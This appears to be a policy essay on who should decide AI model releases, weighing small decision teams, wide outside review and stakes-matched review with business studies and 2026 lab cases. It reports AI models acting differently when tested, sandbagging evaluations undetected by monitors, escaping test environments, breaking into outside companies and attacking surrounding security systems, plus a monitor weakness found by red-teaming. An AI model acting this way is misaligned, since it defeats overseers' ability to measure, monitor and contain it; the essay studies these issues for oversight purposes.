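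Eisenhardt found no clear link between how much power a chief executive held and how fast the firm decided. Some autocrats were fast and others were slow. At the firm she calls Alpha, the chief executive worked alone on a product plan for most of a year, and then his whole team rejected it. Less than a month before the annual meeting, he chose a different product without consulting anyone. Eisenhardt noticed that slow teams tended to make snap choices like this when a deadline forced them to act.

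All four fast teams settled disagreements the same way, which one executive called "consensus with qualification". Everyone took part and tried to agree. If they couldn't, the chief executive made the choice, often with the executive whose area it concerned. Presidential, one of the slow firms, waited for full consensus, and an executive there complained that this gave everyone a veto. The chief executives of the fast teams heard from the whole team but relied most on one or two very experienced colleagues.

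For an AI lab, the study's evidence supports having a single decider and few vetoes. It gives much less support to a narrow review, because the fast teams heard from all their senior people and used more information than the slow ones. But those senior people were only a handful of executives, so the study can't show whether dozens of outside testers would have slowed the teams down.

The fast firms also performed better. Zap's sales grew by at least 25% a quarter, while one of the slow firms went bankrupt within a year. Eisenhardt calls the evidence on performance "tenuous", because a company's results depend on many other things. She also warns that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive could be fatal. The study covered only eight firms, and good management may also have made some of them both faster and more profitable.

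### Later tests of speed

Larger studies have partly supported her. Judge and Miller (1991) found that fast deciders considered many alternatives at once in every setting they studied, but performed better only in fast-moving industries. Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, followed 318 chief executives from 1996 to 2000 and found that faster decisions went with higher growth and profit. Kolev, Dykes and colleagues (2025), in *Fast or Slow?*, pooled 127 studies of speed in deciding, carrying out decisions and responding to rivals. They put the average effect of decision speed on company performance at 0.21. If that is a correlation, the usual measure in such work, decision speed accounts for only about 4% of the variation in firms' performance. The effect also varied with the setting and how researchers measured it.

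Other results link fast decisions to worse outcomes. Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast*, cite a 2005 study in which new firms that decided quickly were less likely to survive, and a 2002 case study of a company that made ever faster decisions until it went bankrupt. Their own study of 117 UK firms is more relevant to safety because it measures the quality of decisions instead of profits. At each firm, one executive reported how fast a decision was made and another rated how good it was. In fast-changing markets, faster decisions were better when resources were plentiful, but worse when resources were scarce and competition was fierce. Shepherd and colleagues explain that a firm with money to spare can correct a bad choice, while a struggling firm may not get the chance.

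It's hard to say which group the frontier labs belong to, since they have enormous resources and fierce competitors. A larger problem with applying any of these results to them is that the studies measure only how a decision turned out for the company that made it. A lab can recover from a bad release that does lasting damage to other people, and by that measure the release would count as a success.

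### Small teams and disruptive research

Supporters of small teams can also cite a 2019 paper in *Nature*, in which Wu, Wang and Evans argued that small teams in science disrupt their fields with new ideas while large teams develop existing ones. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), used data on more than 50 million teams and recommended supporting both kinds.

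The finding depends on a measure called the disruption index. To score a scientific paper, researchers sort later papers into three groups: those that cite the paper but none of its references (F), those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references (B), and those that cite its references but not the paper (R). The score is (F - B) / (F + B + R). It is close to 1 if later researchers cite the paper but not the work it builds on, and negative if they mostly cite both.

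Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, think the measure produced the result. Larger teams cite more references, and a longer reference list lowers the score by itself. Suppose a paper has 10 later papers in group F, 5 in B and 5 in R. Its score is (10 − 5)/20, or 0.25. Now suppose the same paper had a longer reference list. Three of the papers in F cite one of the added references, so they move to B, and 10 more papers that cite the added references join R. The score falls to (7 − 8)/30, or −1/30, although the research is the same.

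To test this, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. Larger teams then scored as more disruptive. Deleting references changes more than the length of the list, so they also built a new measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. The new measure was better at identifying recognized breakthroughs, such as Nobel Prize-winning research, and larger teams scored higher on it too.

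Lin, Li and Wu (2025) had already defended the original finding in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They reported that it held after adjusting for the number of references, and that small teams' influence takes a decade or more to show. But when Huang and Xie equalized the number of references, larger teams scored higher whether citations were counted over 2 years, 30 years or with no time limit. For scientific papers, the advantage of small teams now looks doubtful. The original work also covered patents and software, which the new analysis does not.

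Even if small teams did produce more disruptive research, this would be a weak guide to approving a model. A research group can do very well if one idea in a hundred changes its field, because the rest do little harm, but a safety review can fail badly by missing one serious fault in a hundred. The finding is about who comes up with new ideas, so at most it could help a lab decide how to organize the people who build its models.

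### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The New York Times reported the following February that executives had told staff in mid-November to release a chatbot, and that it launched about two weeks later. OpenAI treated it as a minor research preview. Willison (2023) quotes an account from The Atlantic in which many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realize the launch had happened. Some who knew about it bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

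Nobody told the board in advance either, according to two people who served on it. Helen Toner said in a podcast interview that the directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Fortune, 2024), and she repeated this in testimony in May 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis testified in the same trial that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication with it (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

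Neither witness was neutral. Toner was on the board that fired Altman in 2023. Zilis works for a company owned by Elon Musk, who brought the lawsuit, and she is the mother of four of his children. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so its outcome doesn't settle what the board knew about ChatGPT.

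Defenders of small teams can point out that nobody consults a board about a minor research preview. A wider review would probably have relied on the same mistaken forecast, and OpenAI learned more about demand in five days than it could have in months of meetings.

Critics of small teams can cite the same forecast. The most optimistic guess was too low by a factor of at least ten, which suggests that the insiders didn't understand what they were releasing. If safety staff and directors don't know about a launch, the staff can't prepare for misuse and the directors can't hold anyone accountable for the decision. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and that doubts were growing about whether its oversight of the business meant anything.

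The defenders are probably right that a longer review would not have predicted a million users, but that doesn't excuse OpenAI's failure to tell the board and the safety staff about the launch. It could have told them in an afternoon, without giving any of them a veto, and still let a small team decide. The launch most weakens the argument from accountability, which only works if the people above the decider know what is going on. OpenAI later promised to brief a board committee before major releases, but that still depends on somebody recognizing a release as major, and in November 2022 few people at OpenAI would have called ChatGPT a major release.

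## The case for wide review before release

People who favour wide review want much more than advance notice to the board and safety staff. They argue that no product team knows enough to judge every serious risk and that the people making the decision profit from an early launch. They also think anyone exposed to a risk is entitled to have it examined by someone the company doesn't control.

### Knowledge a product team lacks

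A team of ten engineers who built a chatbot may include none of the specialists needed to judge its risks. A virologist can tell whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work in a laboratory, but probably can't tell whether its code would break into a browser. A hacker could judge the code but might not know how a suicidal teenager would take the model's replies. Somebody also has to work out whether the model is deceiving its testers, which is a research field of its own.

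Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, doubt that developers can fully anticipate the harm their systems may do outside the company. They also worry that members of a close-knit team will talk each other out of their doubts. They cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart as evidence that outsiders help, since these tests found safety problems that developers fixed before release. OpenAI also says it uses outside testers for their deep expertise in particular risks.

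People without professional expertise can also have useful knowledge. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that developers often come from different places and backgrounds than the people AI harms most. Someone who has experienced a particular scam or prejudice may recognize it in a model's answers when an engineer would not.

According to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models change their behavior depending on who the user seems to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that a lab's own staff may see a slightly better-behaved model than its customers will.

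More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want each lab to bring in several evaluation organizations with different expertise, and to let the evaluators report where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. A chief executive who reads only an agreed summary may never learn that only the biologists were worried.

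The strongest objection to wide review is that outsiders see less of the model than the lab does. Most have tested models only through an API, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The tests can also be out of date. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot answering a user, which is a poor test of an agent.

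METR and Redwood Research faced this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They had six days on site, couldn't query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An OpenAI engineer would have started with a large advantage over them.

But the lab decides how much outsiders see, so if they see too little to be useful, it can show them more. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely to cover it. Anthropic's own staff had missed this despite having better access. The case concerned internal monitoring rather than a release, but it shows that one outsider with good access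 can find what insiders overlook.

### Why hiring the specialists isn't enough

A lab could get much of the specialist knowledge it needs without outsiders, by employing virologists, psychiatrists and security researchers or by asking people from other departments to examine the model. Wide review inside the company is quicker to arrange than outside review, and employees can see more. They may still share the company's blind spots, but together they would know far more than the product team.

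However, employees depend on the company whose product they are reviewing. In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, had left the post in less than a year, and that OpenAI had not publicly announced either departure. OpenAI had moved one of them, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee said that at one point he had been the only person in a safety role with any power. Another former employee said they could never tell what OpenAI had promised on safety or whether it had kept those promises. Both former employees spoke anonymously, and OpenAI insisted that its safety practices were still rigorous. But their accounts suggest that a company can have plenty of safety experts and still give them little influence.

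Internal review can add knowledge, but it can't remove the company's conflict of interest or give the public an independent examination. The arguments based on those two concerns fully support only external review.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a body similar to the one through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Its testers wouldn't work for the lab that built the model, and rivals might be happy to find faults in each other's models. But if the labs controlled the body together, they would all have an interest in tests that don't delay launches.

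The White House accord of September 2026 also mixes the two kinds of review. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company can end its audits.

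### Who gains from an early launch

Suppose that launching a model a month early is worth $100 million to the lab and $50 million to its customers. There is a 1% chance that the model has a fault that another month of review would catch. If nobody catches it, it will do $20 billion of damage, and the lab will pay $2 billion of that.

The expected damage is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, which is more than the $150 million that the lab and its customers gain, so the lab should delay the launch. But the lab bears only $20 million of the expected damage and gains $100 million, so it does better by launching. These numbers are invented, but a lab can reach the wrong decision in this way without anyone there being reckless or dishonest.

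Brundage and colleagues call this a "structural conflict of interest". They say it pressures safety teams to test less or sign off early to meet the company's launch date. Jackson (2026) gives an example of the commercial pressure in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. When OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra that September, some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but found it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make.

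Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds this view and warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. He wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken enough time to make their models safe (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that, in Anthropic's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". By November Amodei was calling for legislation on testing and auditing (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

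The same conflict affects what the public learns after something goes wrong. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies during testing. Anthropic discovered the break-ins only months later, when it checked its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic then told the public, but no independent body could have required it to.

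Freedman and Hadfield point out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes can fly, and drug companies don't approve their own drugs. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent organizations to check whether a lab's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the crudest version of this argument, since the company gave up a launch it presumably wanted. A conflict of interest makes bad decisions more likely, but it doesn't make every decision bad. Still, when a lab does release a model, outsiders can't tell whether it looked hard for faults and found none or didn't look very hard.

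Defenders of small teams can reply that reviewers have interests too. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who work in a company's offices make friends at its Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticize the company. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

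People who work on AI oversight also sometimes move to the labs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines how California should check AI companies' claims about their own safety. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published the report, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. There is no sign that this affected the report, but a reviewer who hopes for a job at a lab has a reason to soften criticism of its models. Supporters of auditing may also have something to gain. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which assess labs, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

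Reviewers can also be biased towards delay. If the chance of a serious fault in the example were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected damage would fall to $20 million, and the lab should already have released the model. But a reviewer who gets no share of the gains and expects to be blamed if something goes wrong may still want another month. This is another reason not to add vetoes.

Several rules could limit reviewers' interest in pleasing the lab. The evaluators' letter calls for labs to use organizations that they don't own and that have no other significant business with them. It also calls for ruling out payment that depends on the findings and for making sure evaluators keep their funding after an unflattering report. Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and standard terms so that a lab can't shop around for a friendly auditor.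 Some senior US bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. No similar rule could remove an executive's interest in a launch, because selling the model is part of the job. Reviewers' interests are a reason to choose reviewers carefully and to have more than one, but a weak reason to leave the judgement to the company.

Independent reviewers also need evidence that the company didn't select. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

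### The claim of people exposed to the risk

Some supporters of wide review would object to a lab deciding alone even if it understood its model perfectly and had no money at stake. A person can lose their savings in an attack carried out with a model they have never used, made by a company they have never dealt with. Brundage and colleagues write that the people most affected by these systems have little ability to scrutinize or contest the results. These supporters believe the people affected are owed an independent examination, even if it only confirms the lab's decision.

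Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses on September 29, 2026 to OpenAI's decision to withhold its Astra model. Fazl Barez of Oxford University called it "great news" that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short. But he wanted a way to establish how companies made such decisions, and independent oversight so that the choice didn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield also welcomed the news, and asked for enforceable rules led by governments rather than AI companies. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed with withholding the model, but noted that the published information didn't show how likely it was to cause harm. All three approved of the cautious decision, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the reasons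 for it.

In a television interview in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions (Fortune, 2025). When asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) want rules that give civil society a role and take more account of users and others affected by AI.

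Outside reviewers such as METR are unelected, like the labs. If a lab chooses its own reviewers from a small field, the public gains some expertise but hardly any control. This is a reason to give the review to a body that answers to the public. California's frontier AI law does this in a modest way. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. Jackson goes further and wants governments to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Such a veto would need more justification than a right to have the risk examined.

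Governments have interests too. Staff at the US government's centre for AI safety, an independent part of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An administration may want a company it favours to launch quickly, or one it dislikes to wait. It also answers only to its own voters, though a model released in California can harm people in Kenya. These problems make it hard to say who should make the final decision, but they are much less of an obstacle to letting several independent bodies examine a model and publish their findings.

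### The risk of leaks

Every additional tester is another person who could leak something. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an older post, lists product features, release dates, the model's capabilities, and demonstrations of it misbehaving among the things testers might leak. These leaks are not equally bad. A launch date leaked to a rival hurts only the lab. Public demonstrations of misbehavior would embarrass the lab, but other people may be better off for seeing them.

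Theft is a more serious danger. Charnock and colleagues explain that outsiders who test remotely often need login details, which a criminal could steal. With deep enough access, the thief might copy the model's weights, remove its safety controls or plant a hidden flaw. This makes it harder for labs to answer the complaint that outsiders see too little, because giving testers more access increases the damage a thief could do.

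Having testers work in the lab's offices helps, since the lab can give them its own laptops, record what they open and control what they take home. If they also had to wait before joining a competitor, they might in some respects be a smaller risk than employees, who may be able to move to one directly. But testers on site can overhear conversations unrelated to their work, and somebody has to vet and supervise them. Charnock and colleagues also warn that few organizations are qualified to do this kind of review. A lab could host a few dozen testers this way, but probably not several hundred.

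Most reviewers need only limited access. A psychiatrist who wants to know how a model responds to someone in distress needs a working version to talk to, not the weights or the company's internal messages. A lab could give fifty psychiatrists this access and risk little more than a leaked launch date or some embarrassing transcripts.

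## The case for matching review to the stakes

Supporters of the third view want a lab to decide quickly when a mistake would be small and easy to undo, and to review more widely when it would be serious or permanent. Consulting fifty psychiatrists makes sense before a lab releases a powerful new model, but not before every small update. They favor small teams for most releases and wide review for a few, so a lot depends on how the lab decides which releases need wide review.

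### One-way and two-way doors

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, set out the best-known version of this idea in two annual letters to shareholders. In the letter for 2015, which Farnam Street's *Unconventional and Determined* (2024) quotes, he compared hard-to-reverse decisions to one-way doors and said companies should make them slowly, after wide consultation. He thought most decisions were reversible, like two-way doors, and that individuals or small groups with good judgement should make them quickly.

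Bezos worried that large companies use the slow process for nearly everything and become timid and less inventive. He found the opposite mistake less interesting. In a footnote that Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett's?* reproduces, he wrote that companies that habitually rush irreversible decisions die before they get large. Rushing is the more worrying mistake in AI, because a lab may well survive an error that harms other people.

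In the following year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, Bezos advised making most decisions with about 70% of the information one would like to have. He also recommended the phrase "disagree and commit", which means stating an objection and then backing the decision anyway. For example, he told Amazon's television studio that he had doubts about a show it wanted to make, but let the team go ahead without having to convince him.

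"Disagree and commit" works well for a change that a lab can reverse next week, since nobody has to spend days persuading the last doubter. It is a poor rule for publishing a model's weights, which the lab can't take back. If a tester suspects a serious fault but commits to the release anyway, any fault will remain in the published model. Bezos's 70% rule also assumes that a company is good at spotting and correcting its bad decisions.

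### What a rollback can't undo

A lab can usually undo an update by restoring the previous version, but it can't undo the publication of a model's weights. Releasing a new hosted model is harder to undo than an update but easier than publishing weights.

The damage from a reversible release is roughly the damage per day multiplied by the days the lab takes to notice the fault and withdraw the model. Suppose an update gives bad tax advice that costs users $100,000 a day. If the lab notices after four days and needs one more to restore the old version, the total is $500,000. But if a model helps someone hack into a bank and steal money, the money may be gone within an hour, and the lab may not find out for a month. The lab can still withdraw the model, but that won't recover the bank's money.

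*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for deciding which dangers OpenAI should track. One is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people either feel it at once or have no practical way to repair it. This is a sensible way to choose where the heaviest review goes, though it leaves harms that build up slowly to lighter processes.

### Thresholds as triggers

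In their safety frameworks, AI labs try to settle some questions about the stakes in advance. The frameworks describe levels of dangerous capability (OpenAI's has two), and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards and closer review.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | Makes existing routes to severe harm much easier | Opens a new route to severe harm |
| Example in biology | Helps people with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one |
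| Example in cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |
| What OpenAI must do | Have safeguards against misuse before release | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified what they should be |

OpenAI then has to turn these descriptions into test scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for the High level in biology, in which a model looks for errors in laboratory procedures. Twelve experts with PhDs also took the test. OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 48.44%.

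The thresholds for the Critical level have less support. In one test, a model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.75 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that choosing a number was difficult. Astra scored 0.42, far enough below the threshold that the exact number hardly matters, but it would matter a great deal for a model that scored 0.7.

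### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they used the model to secure their own software. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with overcautious classifiers.

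In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic therefore had good reason to treat the model as unusual, even if the size of the threat was uncertain.

The restriction was also easy to reverse. When the stakes are unclear, a lab can start with a few users and add more the following month, but it can't undo a release to everyone. Because of Anthropic's caution, however, the defenders it didn't select had to wait about two months for a model of that class.

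### GPT-5.6

On June 24, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the US government wanted GPT-5.6 to go to a short list of trusted partners first, and would approve access "customer by customer". The request grew out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

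OpenAI had already spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its safeguards (*Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*) when it began the limited preview on June 26. Around 20 partners had access, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that the public got the model on July 9.

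OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series, as High in cybersecurity. Its framework required safeguards for such a model but no approval of individual customers, so the government wanted more caution than the framework required. An outside judge of the stakes has the advantage of having no interest in launching the model. But a lab can't plan for a request that arrives two days before a launch, and published criteria for such requests would have been fairer to OpenAI and its customers.

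The preview delayed the wider release by 13 days and limited how much harm the model could do in that time. It was less useful as a test because trusted partners are the people least likely to misuse a model. The lack of incidents among 20 of them in that period is little evidence of what criminals would try.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra on August 7 without waiting for a firm finding that the model was Critical. The finding came on September 1, and the general release followed two days later.

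The evidence was mixed. In the attack on a hardened browser, Astra succeeded after 29 hours without hints from the experts. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical, though a company looking for an excuse to rate it High could have cited that result.

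Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to guard against people using it for attacks and against the model attacking something on its own. For the first risk, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests and set stricter limits on accounts it considered risky. For the second, it trained the model further and added monitoring that can stop a task. It also built tests, based on the Hugging Face incident, that let a model attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests and that Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

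After the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Paying users got Astra, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking skills. OpenAI planned to extend these to more defenders later. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the company acknowledged the limits would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own weaknesses. The safeguards could also interrupt harmless tasks unrelated to security.

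In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. But on August 18 it was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI seems to have worked out much of the standard for a Critical model during the same four weeks it spent judging whether Astra met it. The threshold triggered a heavier review but did not provide a settled definition of "safe enough".

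### Judging the stakes too early

A lab that matches review to the stakes has to judge how serious a release is before the review that would show this. OpenAI's staff considered ChatGPT a minor research preview in 2022, and the company later had to withdraw a ChatGPT update it had thought too minor to announce. Both would have gone through the quick process under such a rule.

A team in a hurry also has a reason to judge the stakes low. In the hypothetical launch from the case for wide review, a month's delay costs $150 million and could prevent $20 billion of damage, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault is above 0.75%. If the lab counts only its own $100 million share of the delay cost and the $2 billion of damage it would have to pay for, it should wait only if the chance is above 5%. If the true chance is 2%, the lab will choose the quick route even if everyone is honest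 about the risk.

Early tests can mislead an honest team as well. OpenAI treats the result of any capability test as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to do badly on a test, could do so without the monitors catching it. A trigger based on test scores fails if the model can hide its capabilities.

Harm can also occur before anyone has classified the model. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments at least three times in the weeks before the Astra announcement, including in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests. Matching review to the stakes of a release does not address a danger that arises while the lab is still measuring those stakes.

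### Fixed triggers and a heavier default

One reply is to set the triggers for heavier review before anyone has a launch date to protect. The best triggers are facts that can be known without a test, such as whether the lab is about to publish weights or let a model act on the internet for the first time. Capability scores are harder to use, but a lab could always require the heavier review when a score is above the threshold and still let reviewers ask for more when it is below. OpenAI's reviewers are not bound by its capability scores.

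Fixed triggers can only cover dangers that somebody thought of, and the lab usually writes them itself. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a US think tank, praised OpenAI's openness about Astra but objected that OpenAI both sets the "Critical" threshold and assesses models against it. The requirements that apply once a trigger is met can also be loose. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for safeguards at the High level "super vague". A reliable trigger is still useful, but it can't make up for a review with no clear standard.

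Another reply is to choose the heavier process whenever there is doubt, as OpenAI did on August 7. The invented launch supports this, because with a break-even chance of 0.75%, the lab should take the quick route only if it is more than 99% sure that another month would find nothing serious. Few teams could honestly be that sure about a powerful new model. But for the update with the bad tax advice, it would make no sense to accept a delay costing $150 million to prevent $500,000 of damage. The default should therefore depend on the worst damage a release could plausibly do, which is often easier to estimate than its likelihood. If every release got the heavy process, the lab would have the problem Bezos complained about, and teams would learn to describe new products as small updates.

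The lab can also take the judgement away from the team that wants to launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases, but only those that somebody brings to it. A lab could send a one-page description of every planned release to fifteen people inside and outside the company, and let any of them ask for a closer look. With that many people, needless requests would be common, so the closer look would have to be short. A short look could still be useful, since OpenAI's first warning about Astra took only days.

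## Whether more reviewers make a better decision

Sending a planned release to fifteen reviewers instead of three is worth the effort only if the extra twelve improve the decision. That depends on whether they know things the first three don't, and on how the lab combines all their reports.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest mathematical argument for large groups is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half. The members' errors are also independent, so learning that one member is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance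 of being right approaches 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

If each member is independently right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are. When each member is right 70% of the time, this is 0.343 + 0.441, or 78%. A majority of five such members is right 84% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right just 32% of the time, and the lab would do better to ask one member.

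The assumption of independence fits AI model reviewers poorly. Secret voting doesn't make them independent, because people who never talk to each other still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence or learned the same methods. For example, if a model deliberately does badly on its tests and five reviewers read the same report on those tests, all five will probably underestimate the model's abilities.

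In an invented example, reviewers share evidence that is sound for five models in six and misleading for the sixth. Each reviewer judges correctly 80% of the time when the evidence is sound and 20% of the time when it is misleading. Each is therefore right 70% of the time on average, but a majority vote gains much less from extra reviewers than it would if their errors were independent.

| Reviewers | Each right 70% of the time, independent errors | Each right 70% of the time on average, shared evidence | Each right 40% of the time, independent errors |
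|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 82% | 27% |
| No limit | 100% | 83% | 0% |

When reviewers share the same evidence, even a huge group is right only when that evidence is sound, which is 83% of the time. Going from one reviewer to five raises the chance of a right decision by about nine percentage points, while going from nine to a thousand raises it by about one. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) likewise proved that, under assumptions they consider defensible, large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

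Getting past that limit requires new evidence, so a lab gains more from a sixth reviewer who runs a different experiment than from another reader of the same report. This favours outside teams that test a model with their own methods, although they can all be misled if the model behaves differently when tested.

Condorcet also assumed that all members are equally competent. Suppose a virologist judges biological dangers correctly 90% of the time, and the lab adds two generalists who are each right 60% of the time. A majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, because the generalists sometimes outvote the virologist when the virologist is right. Each generalist would have to be right 75% of the time for the group to do as well as the virologist alone. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes a similar pattern in tests of perception. Pairs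 of people with similar ability did better together than alone, while unequal pairs did worse than their better member. A lab that wants the virologist's knowledge should give the virologist's report to the person deciding instead of counting it as one vote in three.

### How many objections should stop a release

Suppose five reviewers examine a model independently, and each flags a faulty model with probability 0.3 and a sound one with probability 0.1. Each reviewer then misses most faulty models, which is plausible if most faults lie outside any one reviewer's field.

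If a single flag blocks the release, a faulty model gets through only when all five reviewers miss the fault. The chance of that is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the lab stops 83% of faulty models. It also stops 41% of sound models, because the chance that nobody flags a sound model is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the lab required more flags, it would stop far fewer models of both kinds.

| Flags needed to block | Faulty models stopped | Sound models stopped |
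|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 41% |
| 2 | 47% | 8% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.9% |

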